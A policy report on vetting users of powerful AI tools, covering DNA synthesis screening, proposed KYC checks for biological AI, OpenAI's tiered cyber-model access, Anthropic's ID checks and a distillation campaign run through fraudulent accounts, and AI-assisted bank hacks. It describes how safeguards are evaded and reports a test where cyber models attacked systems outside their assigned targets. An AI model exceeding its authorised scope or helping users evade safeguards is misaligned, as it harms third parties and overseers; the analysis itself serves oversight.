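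| Length screened | Stretches of 200 nucleotides at first | Every order of 50 nucleotides or more |
| Screening software | The company's choice | Must pass verification by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
| Proof that screening works | Largely the company's own word | NIST tests software and suppliers with simulated attacks |
| Benchtop machines | Rules for their sale | The machine must also refuse jobs that verified software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions |

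Suppliers must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The history of bank reporting suggests that these penalties may matter as much as the technical standards.

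The policy's main gap is that it doesn't cover privately funded buyers, so a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to extend the checks to every supplier, and bipartisan bills are pending in both chambers. Until one passes, a future administration can also rewrite the policy.

Scientists interviewed by *Science* welcomed the policy but listed other weaknesses, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of the magazine's report. Esvelt objected that the policy leaves out orders shorter than 50 nucleotides. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in laboratories, and that people can alter existing DNA without ordering any. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get enough money for its new duties.

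*Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson et al., 2026) reports that many suppliers in poorer countries have no explicit duty to screen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that US requirements could spread anyway, because foreign suppliers want access to the US market.

AI may also weaken the sequence check. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) call the new policy a big step but warn that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate unless developers improve them. They work at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that promotes DNA screening, and say they would give screening lower priority if it stopped being robust enough.

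### Three tiers of checks for biological AI

A malicious customer might use an AI tool to design a sequence before ordering any DNA. *Know Your Scientist*, a February 2026 paper by Feldman, Feldman and Anton of Georgia Tech and Yale Law School, proposes KYC checks at this earlier stage. It models them on banks' combination of identity checks and monitoring. The checks would apply to tools that run on a host's computers, such as AlphaFold Server, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

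In the first tier, a researcher applies through a university, company or other research institution, which confirms her identity, examines her intended use and vouches for her. The host decides which institutions to trust, and might ask whether they have a biosafety committee, receive federal funding or have a good compliance record. The host's requirements would be light for a small protein model and much stricter for a model that can design whole genomes. The host would also refuse anyone on government sanctions lists or with a conviction under biological weapons laws.

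In the second tier, software also compares each design the tool produces with known pathogens and hazardous functions, and a person reviews suspicious matches against the user's declared purpose. For example, a researcher working on influenza vaccines has good reason to generate something that resembles a viral protein, but if a user who claims to study mitochondria does so, the host can freeze the output and investigate.

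The third tier adds a record of behaviour over time. One odd result may be harmless, but repeated flagged designs or unusual access patterns could trigger a review. A person, not software, would decide whether to suspend the account.

A host could cut off a user who broke the rules, and eventually an institution that kept vouching for such users. Hosts would share lists of those they had excluded so that an offender couldn't move to another tool. Feldman and colleagues argue that companies could start immediately, without a new law. They compare the arrangement to the federal programme for dangerous pathogens, in which the government sets the rules and screens individuals while registered institutions control daily access.

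### Why the authors would check users

Feldman and colleagues think that filtering content is a poor main defence in biology. Users can get around keyword filters, and comparison with known pathogens misses new designs that resemble none of them. Judging such a design by its function would require predicting whether an unfamiliar protein is harmful, which current methods cannot do reliably. A host that relied on filters would therefore have to block much honest research or let dangerous work through. Feldman and colleagues consider it more practical to check whether the user is trustworthy, because institutions already vet the researchers they employ.

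Their criticism of filters is persuasive, but it also applies to parts of their own scheme. The second tier uses the same comparisons with known pathogens, and the third partly relies on the resulting flags, so both might miss something harmful and entirely new designed by a vetted user. They reply that the flags only have to prompt a human review, and that the software can improve. Google DeepMind has since built a prototype watermark for AI-generated proteins, described in NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. It could help DNA companies recognise AI-made designs, but not determine whether those designs are dangerous.

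Evidence that checking users works better is also limited. The paper does not test its proposed scheme, and nobody knows how much crime the banking checks prevent. In Esvelt's test, nearly every company's customer check failed too. The proposed scheme should do better against that deception, because the buyer would have needed a trusted institution to vouch for him, not just the name of an organisation. This depends on the institution examining each request properly, and the paper gives no evidence on how often that would happen.

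### Who could be shut out, and who could get through

Independent researchers have no institution to apply through, so Feldman and colleagues propose letting an institution sponsor outsiders, such as visiting scholars or collaborators, and take responsibility for supervising them. They also argue that few people outside institutions need a tool that could help design a pandemic pathogen, since a design has little practical use until someone tests it in a laboratory.

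This is a good argument for restricting the most dangerous tools, but a weaker one for restricting the rest. A sponsor would risk its own access for someone it doesn't employ, so it may refuse. Under the proposal, an institution's refusal would count as a further sign of risk, so a capable researcher with no connections could look suspicious merely because nobody knows her.

Poorer institutions would have a similar problem. A small university abroad may have no biosafety committee, US federal funding or previous dealings with the host. The lower bar for low-risk tools would help, but the authors leave the exact criteria, review times and appeals to each host. They expect a single request to add little to the approvals researchers already need, but many requests could add up for an institution. Esvelt expects the new DNA policy alone to give biosafety officers much more work, 王 reports, and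 the same officers might well have to vet users of AI tools.

A vetted scientist with a real job and a plausible project could also do harm by exploring a tool's limits slowly, so that no single request stood out. The paper acknowledges that its third tier would struggle to detect this and that no access control fully solves the problem. A government could also set up a front institution to vouch for its own people. The paper responds that banks have learned to trace owners hidden behind layers of companies, and that the scheme is mainly meant to deter people acting alone. If the scheme failed to stop an insider, investigators would still have his name and a record of what he did.

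The scheme cannot control the many biological AI tools that are already free to download. Feldman and colleagues conclude that developers must not open-source the tools the scheme is meant to cover. They suggest that the government use funding conditions or export controls to keep the most capable models on hosts' computers, and they expect this to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities but not stop it. These measures would not affect copies that people already have, and researchers could no longer run a new model without asking permission.

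Someone who designs a pathogen on his own computer usually still has to obtain DNA to make it. If the design is new enough to pass the sequence check, the DNA company's check on the customer may be the last chance to stop him. The new US policy requires customer checks only of companies that want to sell to federally funded researchers.

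## OpenAI's vetted access to cybersecurity models

The extortionist in the opening example and a security engineer at the hospital might both ask a model to find weaknesses in the same patient-record software, though only the engineer wants to repair them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could serve either purpose. A developer that refuses the request leaves the hospital with weaker defences, but one that answers it may be helping the attacker. Because a developer can't tell the purpose from the wording alone, OpenAI also considers who is asking.

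Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were already meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. In July 2026, commercial models also refused much of Hugging Face's forensic work.

### Differential access

Security researchers use the term differential access for giving defenders more AI capability than everyone else. Under this strategy, a developer promotes access to a low-risk model, for example by publishing it or subsidising defenders who use it. The developer manages access to a riskier model by checking customers and limiting what each may do. If a model would give its users something like the hacking ability of a state, the developer denies access by default and makes a few exceptions.

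The developer also considers how securely a defender can use the tool and how many other people depend on that defender. A company that protects thousands of hospitals would rate highly on both. A small rural hospital is vital to its patients but may be unable to keep a powerful hacking tool safe, so it might be better for a trusted organisation to run security tests on its behalf.

The main argument against refusing everyone access is that attackers can still steal a model, build their own, or use an open-weight model that is slightly behind the best. Defenders would then face AI attacks without having used similar tools to prepare.

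Under managed access, a customer first applies with evidence of who they are and what they plan to do. The developer then authorizes them to use particular capabilities. At each login, the system authenticates the user by confirming that they are the person the developer approved. Authentication deserves as much care as the other steps because attackers have a reason to steal vetted accounts.

### From identity checks to Daybreak

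In April 2025 OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations that wanted to use its advanced models through the API. In February 2026 it started a cybersecurity programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, together with the model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity online, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed more permissive models could ask for an invitation.

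At first, the programme existed partly to correct false alarms. OpenAI's software looked for suspicious activity and could remove an account's access to GPT-5.3-Codex, which the owner could regain by joining the programme. In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI set the goal that "very few users" would need to do so, and planned in most cases to judge individual requests instead of whole accounts.

In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced a plan to expand access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refused less security work and could analyse compiled software without the source code. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participating organisations, including Cisco, Cloudflare and eight financial firms. OpenAI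 also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to US and British government institutes so they could test its abilities and safeguards.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of what customers could do at each access level in May 2026. A user asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw in widely used web software. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and suggests safer alternatives, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. With vetted access, the same model writes the demonstration but refuses to try the attack on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI was offering to a small group of defenders, builds the tool for that attack and tries it on a practice server.

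In August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers of Daybreak, its range of cybersecurity products. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks, in which a company pays people to break into its own systems.

The newest specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, followed on 5 November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Of these, 588 were previously unknown. OpenAI gave the model first to a small group of Red customers and planned to extend it to all of them within weeks. Google and Anthropic also offer vetted defenders models or capabilities that they withhold from the public.

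### What an applicant must show

Someone applying alone can get only Blue. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) described both tiers as available to approved individuals, but Red now takes applications only from organisations, although a few individuals have access as exceptions. The individual process, as OpenAI describes it, runs as follows:

1. The applicant must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan.
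2. She turns on Advanced Account Security and registers two secure ways to sign in. At least one must be a physical security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone.
3. She saves recovery keys and signs in again. Passwords and codes sent by email or text message no longer work on her account.
4. She verifies her identity.
5. She selects the physical key she will use for Daybreak and waits for a decision, which may be a refusal even if she has completed every step.

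The identity check includes a government ID and other signals, such as the condition of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Persona, an outside company, carries out the check. Some people will object to giving Persona their ID.

The ID check links the account to a real person, and the key helps keep other people out of it. The secret credential stays on the device, so an attacker can't easily capture it with a fake login page or copy it to another machine. From June, OpenAI required individuals using its most permissive models to use Advanced Account Security. By August it had announced that individual members would need a hardware key from 1 September, and it later moved the deadline to 1 October. Anyone who missed it would go back to ordinary access.

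Under this protection, a member who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently. A member who loses every key but still has a recovery code must wait 48 hours to complete the recovery, about as long as the whole intrusion at Hugging Face lasted. A second key avoids the delay, but OpenAI makes it optional if the member has another secure way to sign in.

An organisation applies through an administrator, and OpenAI may ask about its security skills, its planned work and the workspace it will use. OpenAI can verify the organisation as a whole instead of checking each employee's ID. Under the rules published in May, an organisation could also attest that its own login system resists phishing, whereas an individual had to adopt OpenAI's account security.

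Once OpenAI approves an organisation, the organisation's own administrators decide which employees get access. They must keep Daybreak away from customers and other outsiders. Feldman and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement, in which universities vouch for the scientists who use biological AI tools. Both arrangements are weak because they depend on the institution to screen people carefully. A bank's administrators may know its staff much better than OpenAI could, but if they are careless, a dishonest contractor could get access through the bank's approval.

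### What each tier unlocks

The table is based on the latest version of OpenAI's help page, from late 2026. "Fewer refusals" applies only after the user or administrator turns on Daybreak.

| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
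| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing users only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

A freelance researcher with Blue approval therefore gets no extra help from GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest general model. OpenAI said in November it was extending early testing of GPT-6 Astra through Blue to more organisations and individual researchers, but the help page still lists standard safeguards for Blue users outside organisations with Red approval.

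Blue also makes little difference to the most sensitive requests, such as those for advanced work like chaining several exploits together or getting past a login. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%.

One of OpenAI's examples is a request for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies, the small files that can keep a user signed in to websites. GPT-5.6 Sol refused with or without Blue, and GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Such a program could be used by a security team to test its company's laptops or by a thief to take over people's accounts. Because GPT-5.6-Cyber doesn't refuse the request, OpenAI has to rely on having vetted the customer properly and on noticing misuse afterwards.

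To use GPT-6 Cyber, a customer needs both Red approval and a separate approval for this model, and OpenAI first verifies the customer's security setup. API requests must come from network addresses that the customer has registered, which makes a stolen API key less useful. Customers with a zero-data-retention arrangement, under which OpenAI doesn't keep their requests, must set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing before they can use the model. OpenAI had warned in April that it might limit permissive models in settings where it can't see what customers do.

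Some safeguards apply to every user, including those with Red. OpenAI's systems can still block or slow a request or send it to another model, and a model can refuse. Users may test only systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

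### The verification fault

At some point in 2026, OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It apologised and told those users to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. The notice doesn't give a date or the number of accounts, or explain what the fault was. The fault matters for safety if it let in people who should have failed the check, and removing their access would then be a sensible precaution. The removal also interrupted the work of honest members who had done what OpenAI asked.

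An applicant who fails verification can try again only if the system offers another attempt. OpenAI's support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full explanation would help impostors. But OpenAI could have a second person review disputed refusals without revealing how the checks work. Otherwise, an honest researcher whose documents the software misreads may never find out what to correct.

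### Who gets left out

Daybreak is not available in every region. OpenAI says it cannot approve the excluded users under its current identity and eligibility requirements. That may be a real limit, since a check does little if nobody can verify the documents. Still, a hospital in an excluded country has weaker tools to defend itself against the same attackers.

O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that a head start for defenders is useful but argues that it favours companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts. Those companies depend on open-source software, whose independent maintainers cannot afford such contracts. When GPT-5.4-Cyber came out, Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI spoke of democratising access but required an additional application for its best security tools.

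Buying a contract from OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval, and individuals can apply for Blue. The company set aside $10 million in API credits for security teams, and by April it had offered free security scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Maintainers who aren't allowed to use a model can still benefit from it. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and its maker, Mozilla, has fixed many of them, as Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*.

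These measures address much of the complaint about money. They do less for a volunteer who maintains a small program that thousands of companies rely on. She may not work for any organisation that could apply for Red. She may also receive a long list of flaws that somebody else's model has found, and then have to check and repair them with a weaker model. OpenAI could help her by letting a trusted foundation or employer sponsor her, as Feldman and colleagues suggested for independent biologists.

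The hardest complaint to answer is that a private company decides who counts as a defender. OpenAI recognised the problem in April, when it wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promised "clear, objective criteria" and more automation. Checking a government ID fits that description fairly well. But OpenAI now also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is a matter of judgement and is likely to favour well-known firms. This is a defensible way to distribute a dangerous tool when supply is limited, but it still leaves OpenAI deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves, and refused applicants can't appeal to anyone outside the company.

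OpenAI could avoid that role by giving everyone access to the models or giving no one access. It partly made the case for openness with GPT-5.6, arguing that broad access would improve safety because the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. It also warned that this advantage for defenders might shrink. GPT-6 Astra has since reached the highest level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework, which weakens the argument for giving everyone an unrestricted model. Refusing everyone would have kept GPT-6 Cyber from Mozilla as well as from criminals. Some form of vetting seems better than either option, even if OpenAI's version needs a proper appeals process.

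### Whether vetting reduces misuse

OpenAI has good evidence, including the completion rates, that approved customers get more help. One customer, the security company SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved in weeks. Large organisations are using the programme heavily. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write).

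None of this measures misuse. A completion rate of 95% would look the same if some of the requests came from criminals. In its announcements about the programme between February and August, OpenAI didn't report how many applicants it had refused, how many approved users it had later caught abusing a model, or whether approved users abused models more or less often than ordinary users.

In a safety test, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber a hard task and surrounded it with other services that were easy to break into. Riley reports that the model attacked something outside its assigned targets in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and that the rate fell to zero with safety instructions. The result matters after the Hugging Face intrusion, but it measures only how well the model keeps to its assigned targets. The test doesn't address misuse by someone with an approved account, such as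 an extortionist who assigns the model a hospital as its target.

The indirect case for vetting is reasonable. Hardware keys and registered network addresses make it harder to use a stolen account, and a criminal who has shown his ID takes a greater risk than an anonymous one. Checking only people who want the stronger capabilities also limits the number of honest customers wrongly flagged. However, a criminal could use someone else's identity or get a job at an approved company. He could also wait, since OpenAI expected in February that many capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. Vetting can delay an attacker until then, but the delay is useful only if defenders fix their software in the meantime.

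OpenAI could test its checks as Esvelt tested DNA companies when he ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. An independent team could apply with false documents, invented companies and implausible projects, and publish how many applications OpenAI approved. The team could also have genuine researchers from small organisations and poorer countries apply, and count how many OpenAI turned away. It would also need to use some approved accounts suspiciously and measure how long OpenAI took to suspend them.

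## Anthropic's identity checks

OpenAI vets people who want more from its cybersecurity models than ordinary customers get. Anthropic also asks some ordinary users of its Claude models for identification, and those who pass may gain nothing beyond their existing service. The company introduced these checks in April 2026 and added them to its privacy policy effective 8 July.

### Who has to show identification

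Anthropic asks some Claude users for government ID. The August 2026 version of its help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, says a prompt may appear when someone uses "certain capabilities", during "routine platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. It doesn't name the capabilities. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* overstated the requirement in its opening, which said that Claude users would soon need government ID to use the service.

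In June, a spokesperson said the checks were for a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). The help page allows checks in other cases too, so users who have done nothing suspicious might still be asked to verify their identity.

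A user whose account Anthropic flags needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card that is undamaged, in date and has their photo on it. Scans, digital licences and student cards are not accepted. The user may also have to take a live selfie with their phone, which is meant to confirm that the document is theirs, according to Mobile ID World's *Anthropic Adds Mobile ID Verification for Claude via Persona*.

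Between June and the end of August, Anthropic added checks on organisations. People verifying a business provide its legal name, address and registration number, as well as their own ID. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the policy's new section on verification applies only to the Free, Pro and Max plans. Separate commercial terms cover businesses and developers who use the API, the route the extortionist in the opening example chose. Anthropic hasn't specified which of those customers it checks.

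Persona, a company OpenAI also uses, collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic decides how Persona may use them and how long Persona keeps them. Anthropic's staff can open the records on Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal, but Anthropic says it doesn't copy or store the images itself.

A user who fails the identity check can try again several times and then ask Anthropic to review the case. This is more lenient than OpenAI's process for Daybreak, where support staff can't override a failed check. A banned user can send an appeal form to Anthropic's Safeguards team. The help page gives no deadline for a reply and mentions no appeal to anyone outside the company.

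### Limits by country and owner

Anthropic's terms also exclude customers in certain regions, including China, but Chinese companies kept getting access through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore extended the ban to organisations controlled from those regions, wherever they operate. Under the main test in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), companies headquartered in an excluded region may not own more than 50% of a customer, directly or indirectly. Anthropic's reason was that the Chinese state can compel companies under its control to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services.

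Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described the block as the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, although Anthropic's terms had already excluded customers located there.

To enforce such a rule, a developer has to find out who owns a company, as banks do. A start-up in Singapore might belong to a holding company in a third country, which belongs to a firm in Beijing. The details Anthropic asks for in its business check would confirm that the start-up exists. Anthropic would learn of the firm in Beijing only if it or Persona traced the start-up's owners through company registers, many of which don't list owners.

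### The 24,000 accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of getting around its limits to train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Developers often distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but Anthropic forbids competitors to do this with Claude.

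MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The companies bought access from resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might reach in a month, so a single account need not have looked unusual. Anthropic found the campaigns by spotting similar requests across many accounts, and identified the companies mainly from technical data about the connections. In some cases, other companies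 had seen the same activity on their own systems.

This account comes from Anthropic, which competes with the labs it describes and used the same announcement to argue for tighter export controls on chips. None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

### What an identity check would have caught

Anthropic responded partly by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people had most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. The wider identity checks followed two months later, but the help page doesn't mention distillation.

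A check with a live selfie would have been a real obstacle to opening accounts in invented names. A reseller can make up 24,000 customers, but each one would need a genuine document and a matching face. If Persona also compared new faces with earlier ones, the same person couldn't pass repeatedly under different names. Anthropic hasn't said whether Persona does this.

A rich buyer could still pay real people to lend their identities. At a hypothetical $50 each, 24,000 identities would cost $1.2 million. Every ban would raise the total, but a company that trains frontier models could afford it. The check would be a bigger obstacle for a small reseller or a lone criminal.

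The check also identifies only the person who passed it. If that person sells or lends the account, or forwards other people's requests through it, the name Anthropic verified isn't the user's. A reseller may also be a registered business that passes every check. Some of the resellers' traffic reached Claude through other companies' cloud platforms, where Anthropic would depend on the platform to know who the customers are.

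Anthropic checks the identity of only some users, so it usually needs a reason to pick an account. In February that reason would have come from monitoring. An identity check is most useful as a second check on flagged accounts, because an honest user can show a passport and continue, while a reseller will probably abandon the account.

### Objections to the checks

Identity checks reduce the anonymity of people using the free version, who could otherwise ask about a debt or an illness without proving who they are. Paying customers have less anonymity to lose, since most have already given a card number. Anthropic justifies the checks by saying that "being responsible with powerful technology starts with knowing who is using it". Taken literally, this would justify checking everybody. A better defence is that most people can still use Claude without showing ID.

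Many critics were more worried about what happens to the data. CyberInsider's *Anthropic to introduce age and ID checks for Claude users* reports that the policy lets Anthropic collect images of the ID, the details on it, photographs or videos of the user, and "facial geometry templates", which are numerical descriptions of a face. If a template is stolen, the user can't change her face as she would a password. SC Media reports that users had also criticised Persona's retention of data and its links to Peter Thiel, who has invested in both Persona and Anthropic.

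Anthropic replies that it asks for the minimum it needs, that the data is encrypted, and that it doesn't train models on the data or share it for marketing. Its contracts also restrict what its partners may do. The June version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* let Persona use the data to improve its own fraud prevention. The August version drops the word "improve" but still permits use for fraud prevention. This seems to conflict with the promise on the same page to use the data only to confirm who someone is. The August version also no longer mentions Persona's duty to delete the data.

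Anthropic uses a different company, Yoti, for age checks. Yoti deletes the images as soon as it has checked a user's age and gives Anthropic only a pass or fail, according to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*. Anthropic could ask Persona to do the same with identity checks, but Anthropic's staff would then have no document to look at when a user appealed, and it would be harder to notice the same passport on a second account. Deleting the images after a short period for appeals would be a reasonable compromise.

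Courts and governments can also demand any of the data that has been kept. Anthropic promises not to share it with outsiders "except where legally required to respond to valid legal processes", an exception no company can avoid. The risk grows with the amount of other information Anthropic holds about a user. If she lets Anthropic train on her chats, it keeps them for five years, so an official with a court order might obtain both her name and a long record of what she asked.

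Another concern is wrongful bans. In October, Russian passport holders complained that Anthropic had suspended their accounts after identity checks, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the cause, and its help page gives only a range of possible reasons for bans after verification, such as repeated violations of its rules. If nationality was the cause, the check went beyond the limits Anthropic announced in 2025, which concern where a customer is and who controls a company, neither of which a passport shows. A Russian who has moved to New Zealand may have left for good reasons, and she can't properly contest a ban unless Anthropic tells her why she was banned.

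Critics also complain that nobody knows what triggers a check. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* speculated that Anthropic wanted a way to bring back its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which the US government had blocked for foreign users in June. That theory explains little, because Anthropic had been checking IDs since April and announced Fable 5's worldwide return for 1 July, a week before the policy took effect. Anthropic needn't publish its exact triggers, because doing so would help people avoid them. But it could publish how many users it checks, how many fail and how many win their appeals, which would make the complaints from Russian users easier to judge.

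Finally, honest users who dislike the checks can switch to a model without them, such as an open-weight one. Anthropic limits how many leave by asking few people for ID, but a determined attacker can switch just as easily.

### The attacks on South Korean banks

In late September and early October 2026, someone used AI tools to break into South Korean financial companies. Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported 40,000. *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) reports that by 22 October, regulators had confirmed hacking incidents at 16 financial companies and the exposure of about 100,000 people's data. The incidents may not all have been the work of one person.

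The US security company CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*. The attacker had left records of his sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in open folders on his own servers. In one session the user asked for help with a security researcher's CV and gave an age of 26 and a home in Guangdong province, China. In others he asked where people sell stolen Korean data.

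CrowdStrike thought the details probably belonged to the attacker but couldn't confirm it. The user had earlier entered a date of birth that would have made him 19 (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). A man who answered a phone number in CrowdStrike's report told Reuters he knew nothing about the matter (Claims Journal, 2026, *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent*). The authorities had not named or charged anyone when *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the findings on 8 October.

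The lead therefore came from the attacker's carelessness, and no report mentions an identity check. The reports don't show that a check failed. Anthropic didn't respond to Reuters, so whether the company had flagged the account or asked for ID is not publicly known. Claude Code can also run on other companies' models. The attacker used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and xAI's Grok 4.6 in some sessions, and Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) notes that the model used in the rest is unclear.

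Even a perfect identity check at Anthropic would have left the attacker with his main tools. He found weaknesses and broke in mostly with ARTEX, a Chinese security-testing program that anyone could download. Its developer stopped releasing it publicly only after the attacks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). ARTEX ran mainly on a DeepSeek model, which CrowdStrike believes the attacker reached through a reseller. If so, even a thorough customer check by DeepSeek might have identified only the reseller.

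A verified identity might still have helped police after the attacks. They had found 28 internet addresses linked to the attacks, but the attacker had used most of them to hide his traces. If he had submitted his own passport, it would have been a better lead than a CV that gave a doubtful age.

The case also shows how much an unskilled attacker can now do. When asked what AI had enabled this attacker to do, Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Moon, "All of it." But Meyers also blamed the victims' poor security. The attacker got into several companies through systems for employees or loan brokers, which Meyers suggested had been tested less thoroughly than the central banking systems. Banks can fix that weakness without knowing who will attack next or with which model.

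## Proposals for internal audit at AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic have published little about how often their customer checks fail. Their directors need this information even if the companies never publish it. At a bank, an internal audit team would gather it for them, and some researchers want AI developers to have such a team too.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023, revised 2024), Schuett made an early and detailed case for such a function. Schuett works at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford and also led the 2023 expert survey, in which internal audit scored slightly below average.

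"Internal audit" can loosely mean any check a company makes on itself, such as engineers testing their own model for bias. In corporate governance, it means a permanent, independent team whose head, the chief audit executive, reports to the board or its audit committee. Schuett uses the term in this second sense. Anthropic has had a team whose mandate is to show how the company's own alignment methods could fail. That work is an audit in the loose sense, but its subject is too narrow for the team to tell the board whether customer screening or the emergency plan works.

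### The Three Lines Model

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, promotes the Three Lines Model for dividing responsibility for risk. The first line consists of the people who build, sell and run the product, and they remain responsible for its risks. The second line supports them with expertise, but also monitors and challenges them. Internal audit, the third line, takes no part in running the business and gives the board an independent opinion of the other two.

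In the case of the man who wanted to extort money from hospitals, the first line is the staff who decide whether to accept his three-week-old consultancy as a customer. The second line might be a compliance team that wrote the rule about asking new companies who their clients are and checks whether staff follow it. The third line samples approved accounts and tells the board whether the rule keeps out people like him.

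Boards need this help because most directors work part-time. They are legally responsible for overseeing risk but learn about it mainly from executives, who may tell directors what they want to hear. If a chief risk officer reports that the risk of misuse is low, for example, the chief audit executive can tell the board if the method behind that estimate is flawed. Schuett points to OpenAI's board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Directors reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. Schuett concedes that nobody can say whether an internal audit team would have changed what happened.

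A board may also hear from outside auditors, security certifiers and model testers. If they work separately, they can overwhelm the directors with overlapping reports and leave something unexamined. For example, one organisation might test a model for dangerous abilities and another might certify the company's login security, while nobody checks whether managers followed the safety framework when they released the model. The directors could mistake two good reports for proof that the framework is working.

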